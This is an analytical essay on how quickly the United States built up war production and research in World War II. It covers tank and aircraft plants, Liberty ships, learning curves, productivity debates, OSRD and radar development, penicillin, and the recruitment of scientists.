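When the first tanks left Chrysler's tank arsenal, it had only 230 hourly workers, compared with almost 5,400 by late 1942. The target was 15 tanks a day, but in the second half of 1941 Time's *Tanks Please* put output at seven. Between early December and late April the arsenal delivered about 1,500 tanks, or nearly 11 a day, so it probably came close to the target in the spring of 1942. The ramp-up would then have taken about a year, longer than it took to build the plant and produce the first tank. By December 1942, with a second assembly bay, the arsenal was making 29 tanks a day. Output had doubled twice since the *Time* report, about once every six to eight months.

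The M3 had serious flaws, and in July 1942 the M4 Sherman replaced it. Chrysler retooled without interrupting production. Carmakers were used to such changes because they brought out new models every year. Starting with the M3 had given the Army more than 2,000 tanks and the workforce more than a year of practice. By late 1942, parts shortages limited production more than plant capacity did. According to Wanek, more than 10,000 tanks were behind schedule that November for lack of steel tracks.

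A converted car plant might not have produced the first tank much sooner. An existing building would have saved at most the five months before the machinery moved in, but new tools commonly took six to 12 months to arrive, and the pilot tank was not ready until April. Putting up a new building therefore took money and steel but probably added little delay.

### What educational orders saved

Firms could do some of this work before an emergency. The Educational Orders Act of June 16, 1938, allowed the Army to give small contracts, without competitive bidding, to firms that could handle large ones in wartime. Each firm studied the design, suggested changes that would make mass production easier, obtained the tools and tested its methods. Procurement officials estimated that about 85 percent of the money bought usable goods and equipment and the other 15 percent paid for training.

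Winchester received an order for only 500 M1 rifles. American Rifleman's *The Winchester Garand* recounts that either side could withdraw after this first batch. The Ordnance Department changed the rifle's specifications while Winchester was still tooling up, when changes were much cheaper than during full production. Winchester estimated that the order allowed it to start full-scale production a year earlier. This is the firm's own guess about what would have happened without the order, but a year is plausible because the tools alone could take that long to arrive.

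The program was small. Bokel and Clark say Congress eventually provided about $50 million, including money for production studies and for storing special equipment. Reed and colleagues say only a few million dollars became available before real production contracts replaced the program. Even the higher figure is less than 2 percent of what the Ordnance Department spent on its munitions plants.

Educational orders were also less useful when designs were changing quickly. The Army placed two for tanks before the war, and Wanek finds that neither did much to prepare industry. Winchester later mass-produced the rifle it had practiced on, but Chrysler had to abandon its first tank design before the factory was finished.

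## From the first unit to mass production of ships and aircraft

By the end of 1941, American factories had made their first powder, tanks and heavy bombers, but most of the increase in output was still to come. The table gives munitions output in billions of dollars, as reported in the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The board valued every year's output at August 1943 costs, so the figures reflect changes in quantity rather than price.

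| Category | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.8 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Ships | 1.9 | 7.3 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| Combat and motor vehicles | 1.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Ammunition | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Guns and fire control | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Communications and electronics | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| All munitions, including other equipment | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |

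In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, the economist Alexander Field (2025) dates the peak of the economic mobilization to November 1943. Total output was higher in 1944 than in 1943 because it stayed near its peak for most of the year, averaging $5.3 billion a month in the first quarter of 1944 and $5.0 billion in the last.

Very little of this output came before Pearl Harbor. Field calculates that by December 1941 the country had spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defense, adjusted for inflation, from 1940 to the end of the war. By Gropman's count, the United States built 303,717 aircraft from January 1940 to August 1945, only 28,776 of them before the attack.

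Munitions output was low in 1941, but it grew faster that year than in the two years after Pearl Harbor. Gropman reports that it rose 225 percent between January and December 1941. If it grew steadily, the 1941 total implies about $0.37 billion in January and $1.2 billion in December, or between a fifth and a quarter of the early 1944 level. Output thus doubled 1.7 times in those 11 months and another 2.2 times in the two years after Pearl Harbor. The peak would probably have come many months later without the prewar mobilization, even though that mobilization produced few weapons.

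Some of the growth displaced civilian goods. According to the board's figures, annual war output rose by $43 billion between 1941 and 1943 while the rest of the economy shrank by $22 billion, both in 1939 prices. Gropman rejects the idea of a production "miracle" for a similar reason. Total industrial output grew 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38 percent of 1921 to 1924. Munitions output grew much faster because it started from almost nothing and took over existing industry.

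### The learning curve

Factories also needed less labor for each unit as they gained experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a given airplane in a given plant falls by a fixed share each time the total number built doubles. As a formula,

c(x) = c(1)·x^(−b),

where c(1) is the labor in the first unit, c(x) is the labor in unit number x, and b measures how fast the factory learns. Each doubling of x multiplies the labor by 2^(−b). If labor falls 20 percent per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

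Suppose the first airplane takes 100,000 hours to build, and each doubling of total output cuts the hours per airplane by 20 percent. The second airplane then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. After ten doublings, airplane number 1,024 takes about 10,700 hours. Cutting that by another 20 percent requires building another 1,024 airplanes.

Output along the curve rises quickly at first and then slowly. If this factory's workforce works a million hours a month, the factory starts at 10 airplanes a month. Adding up the hours along the curve gives a rate of roughly 80 a month after one year and 110 after two. Learning alone therefore doubles output three times in the first year but adds only about half a doubling in the second. After that, a factory that needs to grow quickly has to add workers, shifts or machines.

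Aircraft production followed this pattern only loosely. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, lists the hours needed to build each of seven types of aircraft in January 1943 and January 1944. The reductions ranged from 28 percent for the B-25 bomber to 59 percent for the P-47 fighter. Hours for the C-54 transport fell 56 percent, from 142,100 to 62,600. Cumulative national output of the C-54 rose from 26 aircraft to 98 over that year, which is not quite two doublings, so a 20 percent reduction per doubling would predict a fall of only about 35 percent.

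One possible explanation is that costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a factory's own experience, such as better tools or ideas from other industries. These effects are usually hard to separate from learning, because experience in most industries grows steadily over time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses the war to separate them. Military orders depended more on the fighting than on price, and they rose and then fell. Ford's production of one armored car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply the next spring, but the labor per car kept falling.

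Lafond and colleagues studied 152 monthly series on labor productivity and the costs of more than 500 military products. They attribute the decline in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time, with large differences between products. By ordering more, a government can speed up only the part of the decline that comes from experience.

Learning was also a smaller part of the rise in aircraft output than the fall in hours suggests. According to *The Production Record*, the total weight of aircraft produced rose 45-fold from 1940 to 1944, while the workforce grew perhaps 16-fold, so output per worker must have risen about 2.8-fold. Output therefore doubled about 5.5 times, and the larger workforce accounts for 4 of those doublings. The chapter names new production techniques as the most important factor, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the larger workforce,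 since assembly lines allowed companies to hire hundreds of thousands of people who had never built an airplane.

Companies also had to learn to manage many more people. The five leading airframe makers employed an average of 3,500 people each in 1938 and more than 100,000 in 1943. *The Production Record* cites a study that found that the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion.

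### Liberty ships

The most famous example of wartime learning is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built in the thousands. Workers in Baltimore laid the keel of the first, the *Patrick Henry*, in April 1941 and delivered the ship 244 days later. By 1943, a typical Liberty ship took about 40 days to build. In November 1942, a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel.

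The *Peary* was partly a publicity stunt, and its build time depends heavily on when the count starts. Workers had assembled large sections of the ship before they laid the keel, so counting from keel laying leaves out much of the labor. The same is true to a lesser degree of the 40-day ships, because yards increasingly welded sections together elsewhere and then lifted them onto the slipway (the ramp where a ship is built). This freed the slipway sooner for the next ship, but time on the slipway fell by more than the labor needed to build each ship did.

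Early studies credited most of the fall in labor hours to learning. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, took data on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships from wartime records in the National Archives. The estimated rate of learning depended on whether the calculation included the new capital. Lafond and colleagues read the study as showing that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that more equipment explained most of the gain in labor productivity. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by sacrificing quality.

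The ships did arrive faster, whatever the cause. But if cranes and welding equipment accounted for much of the speedup, a government that only places large orders and waits for workers to learn will gain less speed than it expects. It also has to pay for the equipment and wait for it to arrive. The loss of quality matters less when cargo ships are being sunk quickly, although cracked hulls were a serious problem in the Liberty fleet.

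### Willow Run

Ford tried to skip the slow early stage of aircraft production. Aircraft companies traditionally built each plane in one place, with skilled mechanics adjusting the parts until they fit. At Willow Run, near Detroit, Ford set out to build the four-engine B-24 bomber on a full assembly line from the start and aimed for one bomber an hour.

| Event | Date | Months after groundbreaking |
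|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking | April 1941 | 0 |
| First B-24 assembled | September 1942 | 17 |
| Total of 56 bombers built | End of 1942 | 20 |
| Peak output, more than 400 bombers a month | 1944 | About 3 years |

For two years after the groundbreaking, the plant produced almost nothing, and at one point the government considered taking it over. *The Production Record* notes that Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected.

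The design was one source of delay. An assembly line needs exact drawings, but the B-24's existing drawings covered only about 80 percent of the aircraft and often contradicted one another, because skilled mechanics had been filling the gaps from memory. Ford replaced 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000.

Design changes then made some of the new tools obsolete. Ford had to make 372 changes to its first version of the bomber, and they took about 290,000 hours of retooling, or nearly 800 hours per change. Each change costs more when a company has spent more on special tools. A mechanic in a workshop can often make a change by cutting a part differently, but on an assembly line the same change may require a new die or fixture and may hold up every later station that depends on the part.

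Pilots needed better guns, armor and fuel tanks, so aircraft makers could not refuse all design changes. As a compromise, they built aircraft in batches called blocks. The factory froze the design for each block, collected the changes that came in, and introduced them together at the start of the next. Toolmakers could prepare for the new block while the line was still building the old one, so the factory lost time once per block instead of once per change.

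Aircraft built late in a block were therefore already out of date when they left the factory. Many went on to modification centers, where workers installed the latest equipment. The first center opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and at their peak the centers employed more than 45,000 people. The work was inefficient because mechanics had to open up finished aircraft, often outdoors. *The Production Record* judges that before 1944 the Army could have avoided much of it only by delaying production unacceptably. The centers also added to the lead time, since a bomber counted as factory output might still need weeks of work before it was ready for combat.

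Ford's Willow Run plant built about 6,800 complete bombers with very little labor per aircraft, but by the time it was running well, the Army wanted the larger B-29. Ford's method suited a long war with a stable design. A government that needs bombers within two years may do better with a less efficient factory that starts sooner.

Even experienced aircraft companies took years to reach mass production. Most American warplanes took two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and more than another year to reach the five-hundredth. According to War Production Board figures, P-47 production rose from one aircraft in 1941 to 532 in 1942 and 4,428 in 1943. Design of nearly every type that the United States built in large numbers had begun before June 1940, a head start that new factories could not have replaced.

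### Factories at the limit of their capacity

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) finds that wartime aircraft plants already running at full capacity responded to more orders by becoming more productive. Economists usually assume that such plants cannot respond without new buildings, machines or workers. The study uses monthly reports from 61 plants, which made 83 models on 204 production lines, counting each model in each plant as one line. The reports give the labor that went into the last plane delivered each month, including subcontractors' labor.

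The military gave more orders to the plants it expected to deliver quickly, so simply comparing orders with productivity would be misleading. Large orders could appear to have made a plant more productive when its improvement had in fact attracted the orders. Ilzetzki finds clear signs of this problem in the standard learning-curve calculations. The study therefore estimates demand on each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers. When the military needed more bombers, demand rose at every bomber plant, whether or not it was performing well.

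In the average plant, each 1 percent increase in demand raised total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by about a third of a percent. The gains over the following year were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were operating closer to capacity at the start of the war. This held for several measures of capacity, including how many shifts a plant ran, how long its employees worked and how scarce local labor was.

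Ilzetzki also traces how the plants did it. The busiest plants moved 10 percent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, while less busy plants did not increase outsourcing. Managers of busy plants also seem to have been more likely to adopt assembly-line methods and better at limiting absenteeism, although the evidence on production methods is only suggestive. A plausible reason is that managers without idle machines had to find better ways of working to meet new orders.

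A plant's stated maximum rate may therefore underestimate what it can produce after a year of heavy demand. But the result comes from an industry that was receiving money, tools and suppliers exceptionally quickly, and assuming the same gains would be risky where suppliers are also at their limit.

### Field's case that mobilization lowered productivity

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, which would leave it about 10 percent lower by 1944. It had grown by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941.

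Field thinks the main reason is that the war forced factories to switch suddenly to products they did not know how to make. Firms also hoarded materials, and production lines stopped when parts ran out. In a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), Field accepts that learning raised productivity between 1942 and 1943, but finds that this did not make up for the sharp drop of the year before. Productivity fell again in 1944 as factories changed products once more.

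Field illustrates the problem with a factory that switches from the B-24 to the B-29. Labor per aircraft falls throughout each model's production run, so almost any set of monthly figures shows improvement. But the first B-29s take far more labor than the last B-24s, and the factory may end the war no more efficient than it began. On the 20 percent curve above, a plant that has cut labor from 100,000 hours per aircraft to 10,700 would need 100,000 again if it switched to an equally demanding aircraft and none of its experience carried over.

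The size of the wartime decline in productivity is uncertain because it depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much. If it was also three times as useful, the higher price was not inflation, and productivity looks much better. The government was the only buyer, so no market price can settle the question. Field concedes that the year-to-year wartime estimates are less certain than the comparison of 1941 with 1948, between which productivity fell 1.4 percent a year. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's overall argument.

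Ilzetzki's results are compatible with Field's. Ilzetzki measures gains on lines that make a particular model, and a plant that switches models starts a new line in the data, so most of the efficiency lost in switching falls outside the study. Field's estimates include that loss and the effects of shortages across all of manufacturing. A forecast that takes its rate of improvement from a successful production line will therefore be too optimistic if the buyer is likely to change the product. The United States could absorb the losses because it had unemployed workers to hire and civilian production to cut, and munitions output rose more than sixfold between 1941 and 1943 even if efficiency fell.

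## From founding a wartime laboratory to weapons in the field

Microwave radar, the proximity fuze and mass-produced penicillin still needed research in June 1940, so their lead times include both laboratory and factory work. The first American microwave radars went into combat 19 months after the United States received the component that made them possible, and the Army's main antiaircraft radar followed at 41 months.

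### The National Defense Research Committee and OSRD

On June 12, 1940, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, gave Roosevelt a one-page proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt agreed at once and created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) 15 days later. The money came from the president's discretionary budget, so Bush did not have to wait for Congress. When the committee first met on July 2, its eight members were its entire staff.

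The NDRC paid universities and firms to do research instead of running its own laboratories. The federal government had rarely paid for outside research except in agriculture, but the NDRC started more than 200 contracts in its first year. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how it kept the paperwork short. Civilian specialists worked out proposals with military officers, the committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests immediately. Researchers usually started work once they had a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed. The contract stated the problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers.

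Patents were harder to settle because several firms refused to sign contracts that let the government decide who would own their inventions. After long negotiations, the NDRC gave many firms the first right to patent what they invented, and the government kept a free license for military use.

The NDRC's job was to show that a device was practical and then let the military develop and manufacture it. This left a gap between the laboratory and the factory. On June 28, 1941, Roosevelt put the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for development and medical research. Bush ran the new agency, and Congress now funded the work. The budget grew from $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later.

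Bush reported directly to Roosevelt and agreed to take on medical research only once he was sure of the president's support in disputes with other agencies. He had firmer backing than Donald Nelson at the War Production Board, but his task was also easier, because he had promised only to supplement the military's research. Even so, the Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a rival, and Bush had to win over other Navy offices to get around the laboratory.

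### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. An echo from an object 1,000 yards away returns in about six millionths of a second. For an antenna of a given size, the beam's width is proportional to the wavelength. Most sets in 1940 used waves of about 1.5 meters, so switching to 10 centimeters would make the beam 15 times narrower. An aircraft could then get a narrow beam from a small antenna. The obstacle was power, since the best American tube produced only about one watt at that wavelength.

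Physicists at the University of Birmingham had solved this problem in February 1940 with the cavity magnetron. A British mission led by Henry Tizard brought one to Washington that September as part of an exchange of military secrets, and it produced about 15 kilowatts in tests at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Britain had a practical reason to share the device because, according to the American Physical Society's short history *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, it lacked the factories to mass-produce magnetrons.

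The NDRC's Microwave Committee wanted a central laboratory to exploit the device and persuaded MIT to host it. The Radiation Laboratory, whose name was chosen to hide its purpose, opened with about 20 scientists, mostly university physicists. The dates below come mainly from *Radar*, the US government's official 1945 account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy.

| Event | Date | Months after the magnetron arrived |
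|---|---|---|
| British mission shows the magnetron to American scientists | September 1940 | 0 |
| MIT agrees to host the laboratory | October 1940 | 1 |
| Laboratory opens | November 1940 | 2 |
| First echoes, from an MIT rooftop | January 1941 | 4 |
| First test flight | March 1941 | 6 |
| First production contract, for a Navy ship radar | June 1941 | 9 |
| First combat patrols, with ten aircraft | April 1942 | 19 |
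| First Navy aircraft sets from a production line | January 1943 | 28 |

The early steps were much faster than in peacetime. The Naval Research Laboratory assigned an engineer to pulse radar in January 1934, and the Navy placed its first production contract in October 1939, 69 months later. The Radiation Laboratory had a production contract less than eight months after it opened. This comparison favors the Radiation Laboratory, because the Navy's engineers had started with very little money and had already solved many of the basic problems of pulse radar. Despite this fast start, American forces received no microwave sets for operational use in 1941.

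### A radar for hunting submarines

The laboratory's first project was a radar for night fighters. On the test flight in March 1941, the scientists noticed that it was also very good at finding ships. Later that month it detected surfaced submarines from three miles away. In July a British representative asked the laboratory to concentrate on this use, and by the end of the year it had fitted a prototype to a British Liberator bomber.

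Submarines of the time had to surface to recharge their batteries, and they usually did so at night. British aircraft had been finding them in the dark since early 1941 with a long-wave radar, which American forces copied. In the spring of 1942 Germany captured one of these sets. By the end of the summer, U-boats carried receivers that warned them of an approaching aircraft in time to dive, but the receivers could not detect microwaves.

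Shortly after Pearl Harbor, the Army Air Forces asked for handmade microwave sets for ten B-18 bombers. The bombers reached Boston in February 1942 and were hunting submarines off the East Coast by April. In February the Navy also began developing an improved set for its blimps and patrol aircraft. A preproduction model was flying by July, and the first production sets appeared in January 1943. The laboratory had already worked out the main components, which probably helped the Navy's set go from the start of development to production in 11 months.

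From May through July 1943, the Allies sank nearly 100 submarines, two-thirds of them from the air. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the wartime laboratory, reports that U-boats sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 combined. Radar was one cause, along with better depth charges, new rockets and more escort carriers. But the Germans clearly thought they were facing a detection device they did not understand. They painted submarines to hide them from infrared detectors and kept redesigning their receivers. In early 1944 they sent two U-boats to sea with civilian experts aboard to identify the signal, but one boat survived for 13 days and the other for nine.

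It therefore took 19 months from the magnetron's arrival to field the first squadron, and about 32 months to have a large effect on the submarine war. A few aircraft were patrolling with handmade sets nine months before the Navy's production began.

### The SCR-584

Antiaircraft crews used listening horns and searchlights to find bombers at night, but an aircraft had moved on by the time its sound reached them. Early long-wave radars helped but were not accurate enough to aim guns. In October 1940 the British mission suggested that the Americans develop a microwave set for the job, and the result was the SCR-584. It tracked an aircraft automatically and sent the aircraft's position to an electronic computer from Bell Laboratories, which aimed the guns.

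| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| British mission suggests the project | October 1940 | – |
| Prototype tracks an aircraft automatically | May 1941 | 7 |
| Army tests a truck-mounted version | February 1942 | 9 |
| Army orders 1,256 sets | April 1942 | 2 |
| First production set delivered | May 1943 | 13 |
| First combat use, at Anzio in Italy | February 1944 | 9 |

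The order came 18 months after the suggestion, and the equipment reached combat 22 months after that. The truck that impressed the Army was an experiment that physicists had built for their own research. According to InfoAge, a group of science and history museums in New Jersey, the Army's Camp Evans laboratory had to redesign it to meet military specifications. A secret report from August 1943, which InfoAge reproduces, shows that the Army was still running approval tests on the first production models from General Electric and Westinghouse. Camp Evans also wanted the Army to test the first set each company delivered in each of the next four months.

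The date of first combat use is slightly uncertain. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy says that battalions with the new equipment served in Africa, Sicily and mainland Italy. But the fighting in Sicily ended in August 1943, while those approval tests were still under way, so the usual date of February 1944 is more likely.

Production was harder than the laboratory had expected. Its researchers were to hand over a working model for a manufacturer to copy, but a set could match the model's physical design and still perform badly. Few companies had experience with such equipment, and those that did were busy with other war orders. The work also involved hundreds of subcontractors, who needed specifications, test equipment, special tools and small practice orders before they could take on large ones. Manufacturers began sending engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device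 and prepare drawings, and then built and tested their own prototypes before setting up a production line. Later in the war, these engineers often worked on a project from beginning to end.

Less advanced radars could arrive sooner. The Naval Research Laboratory designed a lightweight search radar for carrier aircraft that used a longer wavelength than the MIT sets. Production began in 1942 and reached 27,000 sets, more than any other search radar, and naval aircraft relied on it until the last months of the war. An improved version of a familiar design could be more useful to a navy that needed radar in 1942 than a better one that was still a year away.

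### The proximity fuze

Even with accurate radar, an antiaircraft shell had to explode at the right moment. Gunners normally set a timer before firing, so a small error in the estimated range could waste the shell. The proximity fuze contained a tiny radio device that set off the shell near the target. Its parts had to survive firing and be cheap enough to use only once.

The NDRC began work on the proximity fuze in the summer of 1940 and exchanged information on it with the British that fall. The cruiser *Cleveland* used it to shoot down target drones in August 1942, and the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese aircraft with it in January 1943, about 29 months after the work began. Guns on the English coast started to receive large numbers of the fuzes another 17 months later, in June 1944, just as Germany began to attack London with V-1 flying bombs.

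Secrecy caused part of this delay. Allied commanders feared that Germany would recover an unexploded shell and copy the fuze, so field artillery did not use it in battle until December 1944. The fuze and the SCR-584 made the coastal guns far more effective. The guns destroyed 17 percent of the V-1s that entered their zone in the first week after they moved to the coast and 74 percent in the last week of August.

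### Penicillin

Most of the basic discoveries about penicillin came before the American program began. Alexander Fleming had reported its effect on bacteria in 1929, and a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernest Chain had purified it about a decade later. But the team could not make enough for proper human trials. In 1941 Florey went to the United States for help, and OSRD's medical committee began to recruit drug companies.

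The companies were reluctant at first. The committee showed them evidence that penicillin worked, passed information among them, and obtained antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. A Department of Agriculture laboratory looked for ways to get more penicillin from the mold. The War Production Board found equipment, eventually recruited 20 firms, and helped them expand with support from the Defense Plant Corporation.

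At the same time, OSRD supported research into synthesizing penicillin in case the mold could not supply enough. This research may have slowed the main program, because some firms allegedly hesitated to build fermentation plants that a cheap synthetic version would make worthless. The synthetic research produced no usable method during the war.

Gross and Sampat report that companies were making 40 million units of penicillin a month by 1942, enough for about 40 patients. Monthly output reached 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. If the first figure is for mid-1942, output doubled about every two months until June 1944 and about every five months over the next year. Growth was this fast partly because production started from almost nothing.

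They also give a figure of 425 million units for December 1943, enough to treat only 425 patients a month. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that by 1943 there was enough for Allied troops and civilians. Whatever the exact production figures, mass production came about three years after Florey's visit, although the drug already existed when he arrived.

OSRD's malaria program shows how useful an existing drug could be in wartime. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals and 80 on people. One of them, chloroquine, became extremely important after the war but arrived too late to help during it. The military relied instead on atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944.

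### What shortened the lead times

The magnetron was the most valuable head start. The Microwave Committee had spent the summer of 1940 looking for a strong microwave source without finding one, and nobody can say how long American researchers would have needed to invent their own. British scientists also brought experience of air defense and suggested the laboratory's first projects, so the Americans did not have to work out what a night fighter needed.

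Building small batches by hand saved time at the production stage. In late 1941 the NDRC set up a model shop that could make a few dozen radar sets while manufacturers prepared for large orders. The Signal Corps asked it for 50 harbor-defense radars that December, and five of them went ashore with the invasion of North Africa in November 1942.

The clearest example is a large early-warning radar for tracking aircraft at long range. General Electric received an order for 100 in the summer of 1943 but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The Radiation Laboratory built five by hand, and the first reached the English coast in January 1944, about a year before General Electric's earliest expected delivery. Only these five were available for wartime operations, and they helped direct aircraft during the Normandy landings.

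Crash orders for handmade sets supplied a little over $30 million of equipment between 1943 and 1945, whereas the Army and Navy had received about $2.7 billion of radar by July 1945. These orders worked well when a few sets could make a difference, as with a coastal warning station, but they could not replace mass production for needs as large as equipping every antiaircraft battery.

Close contact with users helped too. The Army and Navy kept permanent liaison officers at the Radiation Laboratory, and by early 1945 about 50 officers visited on an average day. Scientists also went to the front. When soldiers tested new devices without expert help, they often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions, and they could lose trust in a device that failed the first time they used it. OSRD created an Office of Field Service to prevent this, and the laboratory opened a branch in England in September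 1943 to install, repair and adjust equipment.

Military habits still caused delays. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy argues that radar's success in the Battle of Britain led many officers to see it as a tool for fixed air defenses. By January 1943, production lines had delivered no radar intended mainly for attack except some sets for naval guns and submarine hunting.

### OSRD as a model for research in a crisis

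Gross and Sampat think OSRD is sometimes a better model for a large research program than the Manhattan Project, which politicians often cite when they call for one. The Manhattan Project pursued one goal for one customer, while OSRD managed dozens of problems at once and decided case by case how to organize the work. It concentrated radar research at MIT because the parts of a radar have to work together, but spread the search for malaria drugs across many institutions. It also funded rival approaches when nobody knew which would succeed, and followed its inventions into production and use.

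They suggest that governments could prepare for the next crisis by creating emergency research contracts at existing agencies, or a special agency that starts work when a crisis begins. They think the US response to COVID-19 focused too narrowly on vaccines and could have used an organization like OSRD to coordinate research on treatments, testing and hospital care as well.

But they also stress how unusual OSRD's situation was. It had an effectively unlimited budget and a public united by the war. Its main customer was the military, which could order people to use a new device, whereas clean energy technology has to appeal to firms and households around the world. Research is also much more widely distributed today, with thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 research universities in the United States alone, so a central agency might be harder to run and less necessary. OSRD mostly applied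 existing science, and James Conant, one of its leaders, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis.

Much of OSRD's history comes from people who helped run it, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had their own policy agendas. Four case studies also cannot separate the effect of OSRD's organization from the effects of wartime money and urgency.

The radar dates also suggest caution about copying only OSRD's quick contracts. Those contracts saved weeks or months at the start of a project, which was already a short part of the process. More than half of the SCR-584's 40 months came later, between the Army's order and the radar's first battle.

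## Recruiting and moving scarce scientists and engineers

Quick contracts were of little use without scientists to do the work, and nearly all scientists already had jobs. The Radiation Laboratory held its first staff meeting 25 days after MIT agreed in October 1940 to host it. Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb-design laboratory in New Mexico, held its opening conferences in April 1943, about six months after the October 1942 decision to create it. Los Alamos was slower partly because the Army had to build a town there and partly because other war programs had already hired many of the physicists the laboratory wanted.

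### Personal networks and central registers

The Radiation Laboratory's founders first recruited people they knew. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a nuclear physics laboratory at Berkeley, recruited other builders of particle accelerators because they understood high-frequency radio equipment. In late October 1940, about 600 scientists came to Boston for a nuclear physics conference. The laboratory's organizers added seminars on microwaves, and on October 30 they invited about two dozen recruits to lunch, had them sign secrecy agreements and told them about the project. By the end of the conference, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they had signed up the core of the staff.

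New recruits then brought in their own students and colleagues. Isidor Rabi came from Columbia with two of his students. Robert Bacher of Cornell visited around Christmas and decided to join. His colleague Gerald Tape knew only that Bacher had gone to a laboratory at MIT, but joined it himself in February 1942 (ETHW, *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*). Louis Moose, an engineer a year out of college, arrived in May 1941 because his professor at Berkeley had recruited him (ETHW, *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*).

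The alternative was a central register of everyone with a useful skill, which any agency could search. The Portuguese-language article *O Cadastro Americano do Pessoal Científico e Especializado* recounts that the US government realized in the summer of 1940 that it had no organized source of such information. The Civil Service Commission and the National Resources Planning Board set up the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, which sent out questionnaires and put the answers on punch cards. By mid-January 1941, the Radiation Laboratory had already picked up its first radar echoes, but the Roster was still building its index. Roosevelt praised the director's practical approach to that work in a letter of January 16, reproduced by the auction house Swann Galleries.

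The NDRC used a simpler list, which it compiled in the summer of 1940 by surveying universities about their facilities, staff and current research. Its officials came to call the results "the Bible". Surveying institutions was probably quicker than registering every scientist, and the committee mainly needed to know where to send contracts. By October 1941, about 15 months after the committee's first meeting, the research program involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, according to Gross and Sampat.

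The National Roster became more useful later, when laboratories needed junior staff. According to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, the laboratory needed few senior scientists, and its members usually knew them already. It needed many young scientists, but security rules prevented its own staff from recruiting at universities. Around November 1943 it arranged for a Roster official, M. H. Trytten, to spend part of his time visiting universities and hiring for the laboratory, which he did for several months.

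The Roster also helped to place drafted scientists. Hal Behl already had a Roster number when he entered the Army in August 1944. In *Oak Ridge Recollections*, Behl (2016) recalls notifying the Roster of his induction because it was supposed to make sure he did the work he had trained for. The Manhattan Project's personnel office used the Roster, universities and manufacturers to find technically trained soldiers. By August 1945, the office had individually selected more than 3,600 of them, according to the Manhattan District's personnel history.

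Personal networks produced recruits within weeks but reached only people whom the founders or their friends knew. A register could reach the others, but it took months to build and probably helped most once the well-known people had jobs. It also needed constant updating to be ready for an emergency. The National Science Foundation kept a later US register partly for emergencies, but Barisch (1964), in *Some results of the 1962 physics roster*, notes that it had become more valuable as a source of statistics.

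### How fast the laboratories grew

The Radiation Laboratory's staff grew almost 200-fold in less than five years.

| Date | Staff | Floor space (square feet) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1940 | About 20 | 10,000 |
| Mid-December 1940 | About 30 | – |
| Early 1942 | – | 111,000 |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | More than 400,000 |

The American Institute of Physics also puts the peak staff at almost 3,900, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts it at 3,500. From mid-December 1940 to August 1945, the staff doubled about seven times, or once every eight months on average. Staff growth seems to have been much faster at the beginning, since floor space increased elevenfold by early 1942 and less than fourfold after that.

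Only 1,189 of the 3,897 people were scientists and engineers. The rest were technicians, mechanics, draftsmen, secretaries and other support staff. If nearly all of the first 30 people were scientists and engineers, the number of scientists and engineers doubled about every ten or eleven months, more slowly than the total. The laboratory employed 6,215 people in all during the war, so it also had to replace many who left.

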